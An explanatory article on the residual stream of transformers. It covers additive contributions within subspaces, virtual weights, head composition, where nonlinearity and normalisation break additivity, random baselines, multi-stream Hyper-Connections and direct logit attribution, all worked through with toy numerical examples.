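# The residual stream of transformers: additive contributions within subspaces and random baselines for judging structure

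## The residual stream and what a random baseline is

The residual stream is the vector that a transformer keeps for each token of its input. Transformers are the neural networks behind today's large language models, and a token is the unit of text they process, usually a word or a piece of one. Every layer changes the vectors by adding to them, and whatever an early layer computes can reach a later layer only through them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a trained network computes by studying its parts. They therefore study the stream to find out which parts exchange information and along which directions.

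Much of the evidence for structure in the residual stream consists of overlaps between vectors or matrices, or of the damage caused by deleting something. But vectors also overlap by chance, and deleting almost anything from a network can do some damage. A measured value therefore needs to be compared with the value that chance alone would have produced, which a random baseline supplies.

### From a token to a prediction

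GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is still a standard test subject. It is a decoder-only transformer, which processes text from left to right and, at each position, outputs a probability for every possible next token. We will follow the last token, "to", in the input "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

The model looks up "to" in its embedding matrix and gets a list of 768 numbers. It adds a second list of 768 numbers that represents the token's position, which here is the fourteenth. The sum is the starting state of the residual stream at that position.

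Twelve layers follow, each with twelve attention heads and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. An attention head takes information from the streams of the current and earlier tokens and adds a vector to the stream of "to". Only heads move information between positions, so the names "Mary" and "John" can influence the stream at "to" only through them. The MLP layer, which has 3,072 neurons in GPT-2 small, works on one position at a time. Each neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its own read vector (the sum of the products of matching coordinates), applies a nonlinear function to the result, and adds its write vector, scaled by the output, to the stream.

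After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the 768 numbers into a score, or logit, for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities, and "Mary" should have one of the highest.

Heads, MLP layers, single neurons and the embedding and unembedding matrices all count as components. A component reads when it takes a linear projection of the stream as its input, and it writes when it adds a vector. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, gives the stream that layer $\ell$ receives at position $i$ as

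$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c \text{ before } \ell} \Delta_c(i)$$

where $t_i$ is the token at that position and $\Delta_c(i)$ is the vector that component $c$ adds there. The equation is exact. If one leaves constant bias terms aside and counts each MLP layer as one component, the final vector at "to" is a sum of 158 vectors: two from the embeddings, 144 from heads and 12 from MLP layers. Some models have no position term, because they bring position in inside the attention heads instead.

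*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the serial layout that most current models use, in which the MLP layer reads the stream after the heads of the same layer have written to it. In a parallel layout, such as that of Google's PaLM, the MLP layer reads the same state as the heads. Both layouts add their results to the stream, so it remains a sum of contributions. In both, however, layer normalisation rescales the stream vector before each read, which limits how far the effects of these contributions can be treated as simply additive.

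### Why researchers call it a communication channel

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. They trace the design to early work by Jürgen Schmidhuber's group on LSTMs and highway networks, and to the residual networks (ResNets) that followed. ResNets apply nonlinear functions to the running sum itself, whereas a transformer applies them only inside its components.

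A vector that one component writes stays in the sum unless a later component cancels it by writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this, which they liken to memory management. Space in the stream is likely to be short. In GPT-2 small, the 36,864 neurons of the twelve MLP layers all write into 768 dimensions. Components can avoid interfering with each other by using different directions. This is fairly easy for a head, which handles only 64 dimensions at a time, but with so many neurons some sharing is unavoidable.

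The individual coordinates of the stream have no special significance. Rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, gives a model with the same behaviour. It is therefore natural to study quantities that this rotation leaves unchanged, such as the angle between what one component writes and what another reads, rather than the value of a single coordinate.

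### What a head reads and writes

Each head has four matrices. The query, key and value matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ each turn the 768 numbers of the stream into 64, and the output matrix $W_O$ turns 64 numbers back into 768. For the token "to", the head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ from that token's stream and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ from the stream of every token up to and including it. The attention score for token $j$ is the dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$, divided by $\sqrt{64} = 8$. Softmax turns the scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. The head then averages the values $v_j = W_V x_j$ with those weights, multiplies the average by $W_O$, and adds the result to the stream at "to".

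The four matrices only ever act in pairs. An attention score is

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$$

up to the division by 8, and the head's whole write is

$$\Delta(i) = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The QK matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, sets where a head attends, and the OV matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, sets what it moves once it attends there. Each matrix is 768 × 768 and has 589,824 entries, but it is the product of two factors with 49,152 entries each and can respond to at most 64 independent directions of the stream. Wang stores all four factors as 768 × 64 matrices and writes $W_Q W_K^\top$ for the same QK matrix. The product of one component's write matrix and a later component's read matrix is called a virtual weight and describes their direct linear connection.

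### Some linear algebra

A **subspace** is a set of vectors closed under addition and scaling. If the corner of a room is the origin, the floor is a subspace, because adding two arrows that lie flat on it, or stretching one, gives another arrow that lies flat.

**Projecting** a vector onto a subspace keeps the part of the vector that lies in the subspace and drops the rest. For example, projecting (3, 4, 5) onto the xy-plane gives (3, 4, 0).

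The **cosine** of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It measures how closely their directions match, regardless of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. Perpendicular vectors have a cosine of 0, and vectors pointing in opposite directions have a cosine of −1.

The **Frobenius norm** measures the overall size of a matrix as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), the squares sum to 25, so the norm is 5.

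A **singular value decomposition** (SVD) breaks a matrix into separate channels. Each channel has an input direction, an output direction and a gain, called the singular value. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. The same small matrix multiplies (1, 2) by 5 and sends the perpendicular vector (2, −1) to zero, so its singular values are 5 and 0, and it has just one channel with a nonzero gain. The squared singular values add up to the squared Frobenius norm. An OV matrix in GPT-2 small has at most 64 nonzero singular values out of 768, and the corresponding output directions span the subspace the head can write to.

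### Two circuits that serve as test cases

A circuit is a set of components that together produce some behaviour. Two circuits recur because researchers already have an independent account of what their parts do, so a new measurement should pick them out.

*Induction heads* continue repeated patterns. If the text contains A followed by B, and later A again, an induction head raises the probability of B. Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism in a model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. A previous-token head in the first layer copies information about each token into the stream of the next token, so the stream at B contains information about A. At the later A, the query of an induction head in the second layer matches this information, so the head attends to B and copies it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define induction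 heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one in the previous repetition, and must raise that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, knowledge of English doesn't help predict them. The paper also hypothesises that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to predict better with more context. The evidence for this is strong and causal in small attention-only models, but mainly correlational in large models.

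The *indirect-object-identification (IOI) circuit* completes the sentence about Mary and John. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found 26 heads in seven classes that perform most of this task in GPT-2 small. (Kevin Wang, the first author, is not the Richard Zhe Wang of the 2026 map.) Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Induction heads, which use the output of previous-token heads, provide the same signal by another route. S-inhibition heads, named for the subject of the sentence, carry this signal to the last position, where it steers the name-mover heads away from "John". The name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. The remaining two classes are negative name movers, which make the right answer less likely, and backup name movers, which take over when the ordinary name movers are removed.

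The standard measure on this task is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. It averages 3.56 in the full model, and the right name has the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences. A later audit, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small, presumably because it scores success more strictly or uses different prompts.

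The circuit keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference on its own, but it is incomplete. When Wang and colleagues removed randomly chosen heads from both the circuit and the full model, the two logit differences stayed close. When they searched for heads whose removal would make the two differ most, they found sets that produced a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. A method that flags a head outside the circuit's 26 is therefore not necessarily wrong.

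### Random baselines

Whether a cosine of 0.1 between the write vector of one neuron and the read vector of a later neuron is evidence of a connection depends on the dimension of the stream and the number of pairs examined. In three dimensions it would be no evidence, since 90% of random pairs of directions have a cosine further from zero. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, random cosines spread around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, and only about one random pair in 180 has a cosine further from zero than 0.1. In the 4,096 dimensions of the larger model Pythia-6.9B, 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero. Wang counts about 623 million pairs in GPT-2 small in which one neuron can feed another, so random directions alone would produce more than three million pairs with cosines beyond 0.1.

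A random baseline is the value a measurement takes when the structure in question is randomised and everything else stays the same. Building one means deciding what to randomise and what to hold fixed, and the second decision is easier to get wrong. For example, a head's trained OV matrix may put most of its weight into a few strong channels, while a random matrix of the same shape spreads it more evenly. A difference between them could then come from the channels' strengths or from their directions. If the baseline keeps the singular values, which are those strengths, and randomises only the directions, a difference has to come from the directions.

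The same decision arises in experiments that switch off part of a model. Wang and colleagues switched off a head by replacing its output with its average over sentences that used the same templates but had three unrelated random names. Every ordinary IOI sentence repeats a name, so averaging over those would have preserved that information. Their average kept the grammar but removed the repetition, so any drop in performance could count as evidence about the names.

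One random draw gives one value, and that value might be a fluke. The full spread of values over all possible draws is the null distribution. Sometimes a formula gives it, as for the cosine above; otherwise researchers draw repeatedly and record what they get. The z-score then states how far out the real measurement lies:

$$z = \frac{\text{observed value} - \text{mean of the null distribution}}{\text{standard deviation of the null distribution}}$$

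For the cosine of 0.1 in GPT-2 small, the z-score is 0.1/0.036, or about 2.8. If the null distribution is normal, a z-score above 2 occurs by chance a little over 2% of the time. Some null distributions aren't normal. For example, the squared cosine of two random directions can't be negative, and Wang points out that its z-score therefore never drops below about −0.7, so even a perfectly perpendicular pair of neurons would look unremarkable by this measure. A large z-score means that this particular kind of chance is a poor explanation for the value, but it doesn't show whether the model's behaviour depends on the connection.

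Five kinds of baseline recur in work on the stream. Random matrices of the same shape can replace the trained weights. Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score for such matrices from their composition score, which measures how strongly two heads connect. Randomly rotated subspaces keep a component's singular values and randomise only its orientation relative to another component. Random controls repeat an intervention on randomly chosen targets of matched size. Wang, for example, compares disabling a group of heads with disabling random groups that have the same number of heads in each layer. Shuffled data reassign real values, such as labels or activations, at random, which breaks the pairing between them but preserves their overall distribution. Randomly initialised models keep the architecture but not the trained weights, so a difference between them and the trained model shows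 that training had some effect, but not which one.

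## Why contributions add within a subspace, and where addition stops

The residual stream of any transformer is a sum of contributions, even if all the weights are random. Establishing this takes no baseline, and it isn't evidence that training has organised the stream. It does let researchers divide whatever a component reads among the components that wrote it. This division is exact for the whole stream and for every subspace, but it stops being exact once a component computes something nonlinear from what it has read.

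### A stream with four coordinates

A toy residual stream has four coordinates instead of 768. At one token, the embedding is (1, 0, 2, 0). Head A adds (0, 3, 0, 0), and head B, one layer later, adds (−1, 1, 0, 5). A later component reads only the first two coordinates.

| Writer | Whole contribution | Part in the first two coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0, 2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Head A | (0, 3, 0, 0) | (0, 3) |
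| Head B | (−1, 1, 0, 5) | (−1, 1) |
| Sum | (0, 4, 2, 5) | (0, 4) |

Adding the three vectors and then dropping the last two coordinates gives the same result as dropping those coordinates first and then adding. B cancels the embedding's contribution in the first coordinate, and the contributions of A and B add up to 4 in the second. B's largest entry, 5, is in one of the dropped coordinates, so a component that reads only this subspace does not receive it.

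To prove this for every subspace, choose perpendicular directions $u_1, \dots, u_k$ of length 1 that span it. Projecting $x$ onto the subspace gives

$$P x = \sum_{m=1}^{k} (u_m \cdot x)\, u_m$$

A dot product distributes over addition, $u \cdot (x + y) = u \cdot x + u \cdot y$, so $P(x+y) = Px + Py$. Applying this to the stream, one contribution at a time, gives

$$P x_i = P\,\mathrm{emb}(t_i) + P\,\mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c} P \Delta_c(i)$$

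The subspace doesn't have to line up with the coordinates. A component that reads along (1, 1, 0, 0) gets the sum of the first two coordinates. The three writers contribute 1, 3 and 0 to this sum, where B contributes 0 because the −1 and 1 it writes cancel. The same argument applies to any other linear map. For example, if we set normalisation aside for now, a head's query $W_Q x_i$ is a sum of 64-number vectors, one for each earlier writer.

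The parts can't be recovered from the sum alone. The reader would find the same (0, 4) if one component had written all of it and the others had written nothing to the subspace. To attribute the sum to components, researchers have to record each write while the model runs, or work from the weights. Lengths, unlike coordinates, don't add. The three parts have lengths 1, 3 and 1.41, which total 5.41, but their sum has length 4. So we can say that A supplied 3 of the 4 units along the second coordinate, but there is no equally natural way to give A a percentage of the whole subspace.

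### Separate heads and separate neurons

Standard code doesn't compute the heads of a layer as separate writers. Each head produces a short result vector $r^h = \sum_j A^h_{ij} W^h_V x_j$, the code joins these end to end, and one large output matrix multiplies the long vector. In GPT-2 small, twelve results of 64 numbers make a vector of 768. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can cut the output matrix into matching blocks of columns, one per head:

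$$\begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 & W_O^2 & \cdots & W_O^{12} \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \\ r^{12} \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^h r^h$$

This is ordinary matrix multiplication with the terms grouped by head. Suppose for a moment that A and B sit in the same layer, that A's result is (1, 0) and that B's is (1, 1). With a suitable output matrix, the layer computes

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & -1 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 5 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ 1 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} -1 \\ 4 \\ 0 \\ 5 \end{bmatrix}$$

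The first two columns belong to A and give (0, 3, 0, 0). The last two belong to B and give (−1, 1, 0, 5).

*The Additivity of the Residual Stream* (2026), a blog post, extends the same proof to MLP layers. There each block is a single column, the write vector of one neuron, which is multiplied by the neuron's activation. The post also includes the bias terms, which belong to a whole layer and not to any one head or neuron. At this level of detail, the final stream vector in GPT-2 small is the sum of 37,010 contributions and 24 biases. Grouping them in any way, such as by neuron, head or layer, leaves the total unchanged.

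### Virtual weights

Suppose an earlier component has an internal activation $h$ and writes $W_O h$, and a later component reads with the matrix $W_I$. The part of the reading that comes from this writer is

$$W_I (W_O h) = (W_I W_O)\, h$$

The product $W_I W_O$ is the virtual weight. It acts as a direct connection from the earlier component's output to the later component's input, however many layers lie between them. For two neurons, it is a single number, the dot product of the earlier neuron's write vector and the later neuron's read vector.

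We can now give A and B weights that produce the numbers in the table. We assume the token is the first in its text, so each head attends only to that token, with a weight of 1. A's OV matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and writes the result to the second coordinate. B's OV matrix reads only the second coordinate and multiplies it by (−1/3, 1/3, 0, 5/3). A reads the 1 in the embedding's first coordinate and writes (0, 3, 0, 0). B then reads the 3 and writes (−1, 1, 0, 5). The product of the two OV matrices maps the embedding directly to (−1, 1, 0, 5).

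The final stream is therefore

$$(I + W_{OV}^B)(I + W_{OV}^A)\, e = e + W_{OV}^A e + W_{OV}^B e + W_{OV}^B W_{OV}^A e$$

where $e$ is the embedding and $I$, the identity matrix, stands for the stream carrying its contents forward. The third term is zero, because the embedding has nothing in the coordinate that B reads. Everything B writes comes from the last term, the path through A and then B.

### Expanding a model into paths

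Elhage and colleagues apply this expansion to whole models that have attention heads but no MLP layers, biases or layer normalisation. Position information enters only the queries and keys. With no layers, such a model can only turn a token into its embedding and the embedding into logits, so the logits are $W_U W_E t_i$. Here $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and $t_i$ is a vector with a 1 at the entry of the current token and zeros elsewhere. At best, this model can learn which tokens tend to follow the current one.

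With one attention layer, the logits at position $i$ become

$$W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\; W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_j$$

The first term is the direct path, which still contributes only predictions based on the current token, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each other term is a path through one head. The matrix $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$ has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, about 2.5 billion entries. It gives the change in every logit when the head attends to a given token. How much the head attends to that token depends on another matrix of the same size, $W_E^\top W_{QK}^h W_E$.

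This form makes some odd errors easy to explain. If a head attends to "keep", it adds the same vector to the logits, up to a scale factor, whatever the current token is. So a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights of their one-layer models.

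A second attention layer brings in paths that run through two heads:

$$\sum_{h_1, h_2} \sum_j (A^{h_2} A^{h_1})_{ij}\; W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E\, t_j$$

With twelve heads per layer, there is now one direct path, 24 paths through one head and 144 through two. Twelve such layers would give $13^{12}$ paths, about 23 trillion, so the expansion remains exact but has too many terms to read one by one.

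Elhage and colleagues also measured how much the longer paths matter without computing each one. They ran a model once to save its attention patterns, then ran it again with those patterns fixed. In this second run they saved the heads' outputs instead of adding them to the stream, which left only the direct path. In each later run they added the outputs saved in the previous run, which allowed paths one head longer. The drop in loss from one run to the next is the marginal value of the longer paths. In the two-layer model they studied, paths through two heads added little, though they warn that this may change in larger models.

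### Three ways for heads to compose

A head $r$ reads the residual stream to compute its queries, keys and values, so an earlier head $w$ can influence it through any of the three.

*Q-composition* means that $w$ contributes to the query of $r$, and so affects where $r$ attends from the current position. The matrix $(W_{QK}^r)^\top W_{OV}^w$ describes it.

*K-composition* means that $w$ contributes to the keys, and so affects which earlier tokens $r$ attends to. Its matrix is $W_{QK}^r W_{OV}^w$.

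*V-composition* means that $w$ contributes to the values, and so to what $r$ moves. Its matrix is $W_{OV}^r W_{OV}^w$.

The two-head paths above are V-composition. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, because the product of the two attention patterns is also an attention pattern and the product of the two OV matrices acts as an OV matrix. For example, if two heads each attend one token back, together they move information two tokens. Q- and K-composition don't reduce to a single head like this, because they change the attention pattern.

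Induction heads depend on K-composition. If a previous-token head has written to the stream at position $j$, the attention score of the induction head contains the term

$$x_i^\top\, W_{QK}^{\mathrm{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\mathrm{prev}}\, x_{j-1}$$

This term compares the current token with the token before position $j$, which is the match that induction requires.

A head can also feed both the queries and the keys of the same later head. Wang proves a bound on the resulting term based on the two one-sided connections, one through the queries and one through the keys, so the map of GPT-2 and other models has only three kinds of head-to-head link.

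### Where addition stops

Contributions add exactly, but the effect of a contribution, meaning the change in some output when it is removed, doesn't necessarily add with the effects of others. In most studies, researchers ultimately care about the effect.

Suppose a neuron adds the first two coordinates, subtracts 3, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The embedding, A and B contribute 1, 3 and 0 to the sum of the coordinates. The neuron outputs 1 on the total but 0 on each contribution alone. Removing only the embedding's contribution or only A's lowers the output from 1 to 0, while removing only B's changes nothing. The separate outputs add up to 0 and the drops add up to 2, so neither sum equals the neuron's actual output of 1.

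The neuron's input still divides exactly into 1, 3, 0 and the constant −3, so Elhage and colleagues can expand a model up to the input of an MLP neuron, but not through the neuron. The neuron's output can again be treated as an additive contribution, because it multiplies a fixed write vector. In the last MLP layer, the output therefore has a simple linear effect on the logits, if we again leave out normalisation.

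Most transformers normalise the stream vector before each read, so the size at which one contribution is read depends on the others. Root-mean-square normalisation divides the vector by the square root of the mean of its squared coordinates. For the total (0, 4, 2, 5) the divisor is $\sqrt{45/4}$, or 3.35, so A's 3 is read as 0.89. Without B the stream would be (1, 3, 2, 0) and the divisor 1.87, so A's 3 would be read as 1.60.

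B contributes +1 to the second coordinate, or +0.30 after the division. But removing B raises the reading of that coordinate from 1.19 to 1.60. Most of what B writes is the 5 in the fourth coordinate. This reader ignores that coordinate, so the 5 did not appear in the projection, but it increases the divisor and so shrinks the other coordinates.

GPT-2 uses layer normalisation, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and applies a learned weight and bias to each one. Elhage and colleagues note that everything except the division by an input-dependent number is a fixed linear map plus a constant. They fold the fixed part into the neighbouring weights and treat the division as a variable weight on every path through it. If we use the divisor recorded from an actual run, the value read from the stream splits exactly into contributions from the components that wrote to it. But removing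 one of those components would change the divisor, and paths through different layers have different divisors, which makes their strengths hard to compare.

In both cases the normalised vector is a temporary copy, and the stream keeps the original. The older Post-Norm design normalises the stream itself after each addition. *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes this step as multiplying both the old stream and the new output by a factor that depends on their variances and covariance. By the end of such a model, an early contribution has been rescaled many times, so the final stream is no longer a simple sum of what each layer wrote.

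**Attention.** An attention score multiplies two readings of the stream, one for the query and one for the key. Suppose a head's QK matrix compares the first two coordinates and the token in the example attends to itself. The score, before scaling, is $(0,4) \cdot (0,4) = 16$. Pairing each contribution with itself gives 1 + 9 + 2 = 12. The remaining 4 comes from pairs of different contributions: A with B gives 3 in each order, the embedding with B gives −1 in each order, and the embedding with A gives 0. There is no unique way to split these cross terms between the contributions in each pair. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small reads 145 contributions on each side, counting every MLP layer as one, so each of its scores is a sum of 21,025 pairwise terms.

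Softmax is also nonlinear. Suppose a token and its only competitor both start with a score of 0, and two writers each add 2 to the token's score. The token's weight is 0.50 with neither writer, 0.88 with one, and 0.98 with both. Whichever writer is added second seems to contribute much less.

Elhage and colleagues avoid this by recording the attention patterns in one run and imposing them in a second, which makes the logits of their attention-only models a linear function of the input tokens. This gives an exact account of what the heads moved, but it doesn't explain why they attended where they did. An induction head relies on a previous-token head whose whole role is to influence attention, so an analysis with fixed patterns would show very little of that head's effect.

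In our example, B reads what A wrote, so subtracting A's contribution from the final stream gives a different result from deleting A and rerunning the model. Subtraction leaves (0, 1, 2, 5). In the rerun, B reads zero in the second coordinate and writes nothing, so the stream ends as (1, 0, 2, 0). A's 3 and B's 5 are both gone, and the 1 that B used to erase remains. Both results are valid, but experimenters have to specify which one they report. Subtraction measures what A wrote, while the rerun also includes everything that depended on it.

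### No preferred coordinates

The example used the first two coordinates only because they are easy to read. Take any rotation $R$, replace each write matrix $W_O$ by $R W_O$, and replace each read matrix $W_I$ by $W_I R^\top$. Since $R^\top R$ is the identity, every reading is the same as before:

$$(W_I R^\top)(R x) = W_I x$$

Rotating the first two coordinates by a quarter turn sends (0, 4) to (−4, 0) and the neuron's read direction (1, 1) to (−1, 1). Their dot product is still 4. If we first fold the fixed part of normalisation into the weights, the rotation doesn't affect normalisation either, because it preserves length.

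Without normalisation, any invertible matrix $M$ could replace the rotation, with $M^{-1}$ on the reading side, and the model would behave the same. Such a matrix could stretch some directions and squash others, which would change the angle between two write vectors almost arbitrarily. The normalisation step depends on length and so rules out such stretching, which is partly why angles in the stream are meaningful to measure.

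Elhage and colleagues describe the stream, queries, keys and values as having no privileged basis, while tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations have one. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the activations would change what the layer computes. Trained models do have some unusual coordinates in the stream, but the additive architecture alone gives no reason to expect them.

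### Bandwidth and superposition

An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues consider layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, which has 100 times as many neurons before it as the stream has dimensions, and about as many after it. All direct communication between the two groups at a given token has to pass through the same vector. Elhage and colleagues also found that the token embeddings and unembeddings of their wider models mostly use a small fraction of the dimensions. This leaves dimensions for other components to use, but far too few for each neuron to have its own.

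A space with 768 dimensions has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions. A model that needs more can use directions that are only nearly perpendicular, and Wang notes that there are exponentially many of these. Researchers call this superposition. It causes crosstalk, which means that a component reading along one direction also picks up a little of everything written along the others. If the directions are random, each unrelated write of length 1 adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.036. With ten such writes the standard deviation is about 0.11, and with a hundred it is 0.36, which is no longer small compared with a signal of 1. Superposition therefore works best when only a few of the possible signals are present at a time.

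A nonzero virtual weight may be a connection the model uses, or it may be an interference weight, which is a by-product of crowding. Both enter the additive equation in the same way. Crowding is also why Elhage and colleagues prefer to multiply out virtual weights, which separate the stream into its individual lines of communication, rather than study the stream vector directly.

### Several mixed streams

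Some newer models keep several streams for each token and mix them between layers. Zhu and colleagues, at ByteDance, introduced this design under the name Hyper-Connections. The state is a matrix $X$ with one row per stream, usually four, and each row has the full width $d$. The model starts with identical copies of the embedding and adds the rows together at the end. Each attention or MLP layer $F_\ell$ updates the state by

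$$X_{\ell+1} = H^{\mathrm{res}}_\ell X_\ell + (H^{\mathrm{post}}_\ell)^\top F_\ell(H^{\mathrm{pre}}_\ell X_\ell)$$

The weights $H^{\mathrm{pre}}$ combine the streams into one input vector, $H^{\mathrm{post}}$ distributes the output over the streams, and the small square matrix $H^{\mathrm{res}}$ mixes the streams. With one stream and all weights set to 1, this is the ordinary transformer. The weights are fixed after training in the static version, while in the dynamic version they also depend on the current state. On a one-billion-parameter model, four dynamic streams lowered the validation loss from 2.811 to 2.781, while a single stream with learned weights did slightly worse than the ordinary design.

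Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, unroll the update over many layers:

$$X_L = \Big(\prod H^{\mathrm{res}}\Big) X_\ell + \sum_{i=\ell}^{L-1} \Big(\prod_{\text{after } i} H^{\mathrm{res}}\Big) (H^{\mathrm{post}}_i)^\top F_i$$

The state is still an exact sum with one term per layer output. Each output now has a coefficient for each stream that depends on how the layer distributed it and how later layers mixed it. Mixing combines whole rows and moves nothing between coordinates, so projecting before or after mixing gives the same result: $(HX)P = H(XP)$. Within any subspace, each stream therefore holds a weighted sum of the projected layer outputs.

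Suppose there are two streams, both starting at (1, 0, 2, 0), and A writes only to the first, which becomes (1, 3, 2, 0). The next layer mixes them, so that each stream becomes three quarters of itself plus one quarter of the other. This gives (1, 2.25, 2, 0) and (1, 0.75, 2, 0). If B then writes the same vector as before, (−1, 1, 0, 5), to the second stream only, the streams become (1, 2.25, 2, 0) and (0, 1.75, 2, 5). A's 3 is now split into 2.25 in the first stream and 0.75 in the second. B has erased the embedding's 1 in the second stream but not in the first, so whether the first coordinate is empty depends on which stream a component reads.

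Unrestricted mixing can make the coefficients very large. In a 27-billion-parameter model with Hyper-Connections, Xie and colleagues found that the accumulated mixing matrices could amplify a signal up to about 3,000 times, and training became unstable. Their manifold-constrained version, mHC, requires every mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic, meaning that its entries are non-negative and each row and column sums to 1. The matrix in the two-stream example has this property, which is why the pieces of A's write still add up to 3. The model enforces the constraint with 20 rounds of rescaling, so it holds only approximately, but the largest gain fell to about 1.6. The read and write weights are also non-negative, though components can still cancel each other's writes because the vectors they write can have negative entries.

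DeepSeek, where Xie and colleagues work, uses mHC in both released models of the DeepSeek-V4 family, which have 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). The mixing, read and write weights all depend partly on the input, so the coefficients in the unrolled sum can differ from token to token. In an ordinary stream, they are always 1.

*How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether that variation matters in the smaller model, which has 43 layers and four streams. Switching off mixing in the second half of the network raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 1.9%, compared with 41% in the first half. The early mixing matrices lie further from the identity, so removing them is also a larger intervention. But replacing each early matrix with its average over many tokens raised perplexity by only 0.2%. This suggests that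 the early mixing matters, but its variation from token to token makes little difference to perplexity.

The four streams also differ from one another. After the first layer, their average cosine similarity was 0.40, and a typical attention or MLP layer used about two of them. Averaging the streams into one would therefore lose information. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) instead adapts standard tools, such as activation patching and ablation, to work with several streams.

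Researchers don't agree on whether the mixing is worth having. Xie and colleagues found that it accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 reduction in loss from Hyper-Connections, but *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) cites later work in which models without it kept most of their quality. *GHC* (2026) uses the name Identity Hyper-Connections for the version in which $H^{\mathrm{res}}$ is the identity matrix. In this version, each write stays in the streams that received it, and each stream is again a running sum of weighted contributions.

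Virtual weights also apply in these models, but with an added scalar factor. The direct connection from a writer to a later reader is $c\, W_I W_O$, where $c$ is the product of the writer's distribution weights, all the mixing matrices in between and the reader's combination weights. The directions that the two components share still depend only on fixed weights, so one can compare them with chance as before, but the strength of the connection varies because $c$ depends on the token. Zhao and colleagues fixed the early mixing matrices but not the read and write weights. For the read and write weights, they report only that most tokens in a text favour the same stream at a given layer. It remains open how well a single average value of $c$ would describe a connection.

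## Measuring what each component adds in a running model

Because contributions to the stream add exactly, researchers can run a model on a text, record what each component writes, and calculate how much each one contributed to a token's final logit. This method is called direct logit attribution. A related method, the logit lens, converts the whole stream into logits partway through the model.

### The logit lens

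The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the stream after an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(x^{(\ell)})$$

This gives the prediction the model would make if all later layers wrote nothing. The prediction is informative only if the earlier layer already uses roughly the directions that the unembedding matrix reads. Later versions therefore apply a correcting map $\rho$ to the stream first, giving $W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(\rho\, x^{(\ell)})$ in the notation of Liang and colleagues. The tuned lens, for example, learns this map from data.

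### Direct logit attribution

Let $u_t$ be the row of the unembedding matrix for token $t$, with the fixed part of normalisation folded in, and let $\sigma$ be the divisor that the final normalisation used in the actual run. Up to a constant, the token's logit is

$$\text{logit}_t = \sum_c \frac{u_t \cdot \Delta_c}{\sigma}$$

where the sum now includes the embeddings. Each term is one component's attribution. Researchers usually subtract the average logit over the vocabulary, or compare two tokens, because raising every logit by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities.

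In the four-coordinate example, suppose the row for "Mary" is (1, 2, 1, 0). The final stream was (0, 4, 2, 5), and the divisor was 3.35.

| Writer | Dot product with "Mary" | Attribution | Logit lens after this write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 3 | 0.89 | 2.68 |
| Head A | 6 | 1.79 | 4.81 |
| Head B | 1 | 0.30 | 2.98 |
| Sum | 10 | 2.98 | |

The two methods give opposite signs for B. Its attribution is positive, but the lens reading falls from 4.81 to 2.98 when B writes. The reading falls because the lens normalises each intermediate state separately, and the 5 that B writes increases the divisor.

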